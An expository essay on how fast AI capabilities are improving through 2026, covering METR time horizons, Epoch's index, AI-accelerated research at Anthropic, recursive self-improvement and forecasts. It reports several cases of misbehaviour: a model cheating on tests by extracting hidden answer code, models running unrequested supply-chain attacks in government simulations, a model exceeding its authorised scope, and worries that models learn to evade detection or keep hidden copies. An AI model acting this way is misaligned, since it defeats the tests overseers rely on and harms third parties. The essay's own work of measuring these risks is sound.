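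Grace found no substantial jump in either of the study's two AI trends, chess strength and image labelling. Two trends are too few to support a firm conclusion, and both measured performance that people were already trying hard to improve. Grace found jumps more often in products' secondary features than in their main functions. If that holds for AI, the abilities that developers advertise may improve more smoothly than others, such as the ability to get past a login check.

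Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them a jump came at the same time. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that people who see a jump in AI progress should not expect a pause afterwards.

### What the current series show

METR's time horizon is a real counterpart to the last column of the table. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The first four rows below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*:

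| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every five months on average. The growth looks smooth until the last three rows, where the measurements are imprecise. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the horizon estimate for a model that solves most of the long ones has no clear upper limit.

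The range for GPT-5.6 Sol has a different cause. The model cheated during testing, which made its ability harder to measure. METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate is 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR trusts neither figure.

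A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If errors occurred at a constant rate, as in the 50-step example, the horizon at 80 per cent would be about 93 minutes. Real tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty, and a model fails at some short ones.

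*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR published in November 2026, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

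Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. According to Epoch, the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's earlier work implies that a tenfold increase in training computing power adds about 15 points. The index has therefore been rising almost as fast as it would if training computing power grew tenfold each year with no other improvements.

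Scores on a single test can rise much faster than Epoch's index. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent for leading models when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and Astra reached 63 per cent with the standard software in September. At its usual rate, Epoch's index would have risen by only about 7 points in those six months. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing what information stays in the model's context. A tester who used only the standard software would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

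An index that changes smoothly is therefore limited as a warning, because it averages away the changes people most need to know about. Forecasters can use it to estimate how capable next year's best model will be, but not to predict which tasks that model will suddenly be able to finish.

### Whether harmful conduct has a trend

All these series measure ability. Tracking harmful conduct would require testing successive models under the same conditions and recording how often they act against people's interests or resist human control. Only partial data of this kind exist so far.

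The closest evidence comes from AISI, which ran two OpenAI models in a complete simulation with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. In some runs, the models attacked targets outside their task by tampering with software that others rely on, though nobody had requested it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs and a pre-release version of Astra in 29.2 per cent.

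The increase could reflect a greater readiness to attack, greater skill at completing attacks, or both. Suppose both models tried to attack in 40 per cent of runs. Sol would then have succeeded in about 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 73 per cent, and the whole difference would be due to skill. Testers need to report attempts as well as completed attacks to separate readiness from skill. The distinction hardly matters to potential victims, but a developer trying to fix the model needs to know whether it has become more willing to attack or only more capable.

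In OpenAI's own simulation of internal coding work, by contrast, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The two results are compatible, since a model can behave better in everyday tasks and worse in a cyber test. Any claim that Astra behaves better or worse than earlier models therefore needs to specify the type of task.

OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that tests can give a company enough warning to act. But the decision not to release the model doesn't show how often it misbehaved, and OpenAI may have counted different behaviour as out of scope than AISI did.

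Many of the ratings in the risk assessments Anthropic publishes with its models concern what a model could do rather than what it tends to do. In its June 2026 system card (a report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Its August risk report covered a different threshold, for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic can also change a rating because its safeguards, evidence or definitions have changed, even if the model's behavior has not. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

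We therefore cannot combine AISI's percentages, OpenAI's decision and Anthropic's ratings into a single trend. A proper series would keep a set of test environments secret and unchanged, run old and new models through them with equivalent software, and count attempts separately from successes. It would also have to account for models that recognise tests, as Ofria's organisms did in Avida. METR said of GPT-5.6 Sol that such obvious cheating is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people would catch worse behaviour too. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A drop in measured misbehaviour would be reassuring only if other evidence, such as a model's written reasoning or internal activity, also improved.

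### AI that helps to build AI

AI might improve faster if AI systems do more of the work of improving it. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says the company has not reached this point. It also warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

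Anthropic's own figures show rapid change in some parts of AI development. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By September Anthropic was reporting that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, a figure based on ratings by its own models.

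In another test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar task that began with code volunteers had already made 33 times faster. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. People achieve about 1 per cent for every $2,500. AI agents may therefore be better at finding gains that nobody has had time to look for than at improving work that experts have already refined.

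Choosing what to do next is harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude models, which saw only the work up to that point, to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

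OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's researchers' real tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

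### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

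METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, Anthropic would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

Staff in informal polls thought that AI made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but even if they were right, a company might still move only twice as fast. If AI sped up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and the rest not at all, all the work together would take about half as long. Even if that 55 per cent took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2 times, because the other 45 per cent would take as long as before. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already encountered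 the limit because human review of code became a bottleneck.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make checking harder. He defends them in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster.

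METR adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. An earlier system card had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone relying on public models would have seen the change later and less clearly.

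Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August, Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra thought it had, after reading METR's report. If she is right, Anthropic did not recognise a change it was looking for when it happened, which is a discouraging precedent for thresholds that depend on gradual quantities people can estimate only roughly.

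### When feedback would sustain itself

A doubled pace need not keep doubling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing power to reach the same ability. Better efficiency gives better models, and better models help to find the next gain in efficiency. Write A for efficiency, Ȧ for the rate at which it improves, C for the models' ability, and ε for the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself when:

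ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term, the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, is usually well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second term, the feedback loop through AI, has to make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one more point on Epoch's index of AI ability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by around 9 per cent since coding agents launched. They describe the calculation as rough and say the increase per point has been rising.

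A simplified version shows what the gap means. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. At 15 per cent a point, research becomes about 1 per cent more productive, which is enough to produce another gain of the same size, and so on indefinitely. At 9 per cent a point, the second gain is only 0.6 per cent, the third 0.36 per cent, and the whole series adds up to about 2.5 per cent:

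1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Feedback below the threshold could therefore make progress up to two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's finding is compatible with this, so it does not show that Anthropic's progress has become self-sustaining. But the multiplier grows quickly near the threshold. If each gain led to another 0.8 times as large, the total would be 5 times the original gain, and at 0.9 it would be 10 times. So a steady increase in AI's usefulness to researchers could make progress accelerate sharply without any single breakthrough.

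Shortages could weaken the loop at any stage. For instance, researchers need computers to run experiments, so there is little gain if AI produces ideas faster than anyone can test them. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broader ones that matter in the economy. AI could improve very quickly at the narrow ones without changing much outside the laboratory.

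*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to argue that AI progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and can become self-sustaining before anyone notices it speeding up. If companies share improvements, the industry as a whole can cross this threshold even if no single company has. Whether progress crosses it depends on how much each gain in ability adds to research, and the companies publish little of what outsiders would need to estimate this. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research.

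If development speeds up, each new model might still differ only slightly from the last, but the models would arrive faster, leaving less time to test each one before it helps build the next.

### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks are misleading. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. He finds that the real research tasks agents can complete are much shorter than METR's horizons suggest. He also argues that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He attributes the gap to selection, because benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark and real work is messier.

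OpenAI's figures support his claim about the level. By October its agents completed just under half of tasks that take two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time was probably no more than a few hours. In the spring, METR had estimated that length at 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview.

The same figures support Naam's case less well on growth. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, at 35 per cent, than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, at 23 per cent. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Naam's 80 per cent standard requires reliability, which may improve more slowly, as the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons suggests. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. His comparison contains little data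 from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic had not released equally detailed figures.

The objection affects what kind of harm to expect. Long operations that must not fail, such as maintaining hidden copies for months, depend on the reliability that Naam finds lacking, while an attack that can fail many times without consequence needs much less of it.

### Forecasts and what they are about

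Published forecasts range over decades, partly because they are about different things. The simplest extend METR's horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, assumed in its update of April 2026 that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The average since 2019 had been about seven. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the choice between four months and seven makes this difference:

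| Doubling time | Reaches a working month (167 hours) | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | spring 2027 | summer 2028 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 |

These dates depend on the trend continuing and on 16 hours being the right starting point, although METR calls measurements in that range unreliable. They also refer to 50 per cent success on well-specified tasks, so they are not forecasts of when AI could replace a researcher. The group's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), adds stronger assumptions about AI speeding up its own development. In it, AI takes over all of a leading company's coding in spring 2027. According to thezvi, METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic came several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

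In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a joint paper on the pace of AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. If a project takes three working months, that would require a doubling time of between five and six months from the same starting point. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a similar date, but this is a company target, not an independent forecast.

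The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures imply an overall chance of only about 40 per cent by 2050, though this is approximate because it combines two medians.

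Much of the gap between the 2028 and 2050 forecasts comes from different definitions. An AI system could automate most AI research and still be worse than good lawyers or diplomats at their jobs. The early forecast would then be right even though AGI had not arrived. The two groups also disagree about facts, especially whether automated research would quickly remove AI's remaining weaknesses.

Forecasters have recently both underestimated and overestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. As thezvi notes, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Naam's comparison suggests that people who extrapolated from benchmarks expected too much of AI at real work. A forecaster could have made both mistakes at once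 by expecting too little progress on benchmarks and too much usefulness from any given score.

These forecasts concern the abilities that hostile conduct would require, and none gives a probability that the systems would act against people. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. The forecasts also depend on what people decide to do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if feedback becomes strong enough technically, politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially. OpenAI's agents had already caused one delay by August 2026, when the company announced a two-week pause in part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face.
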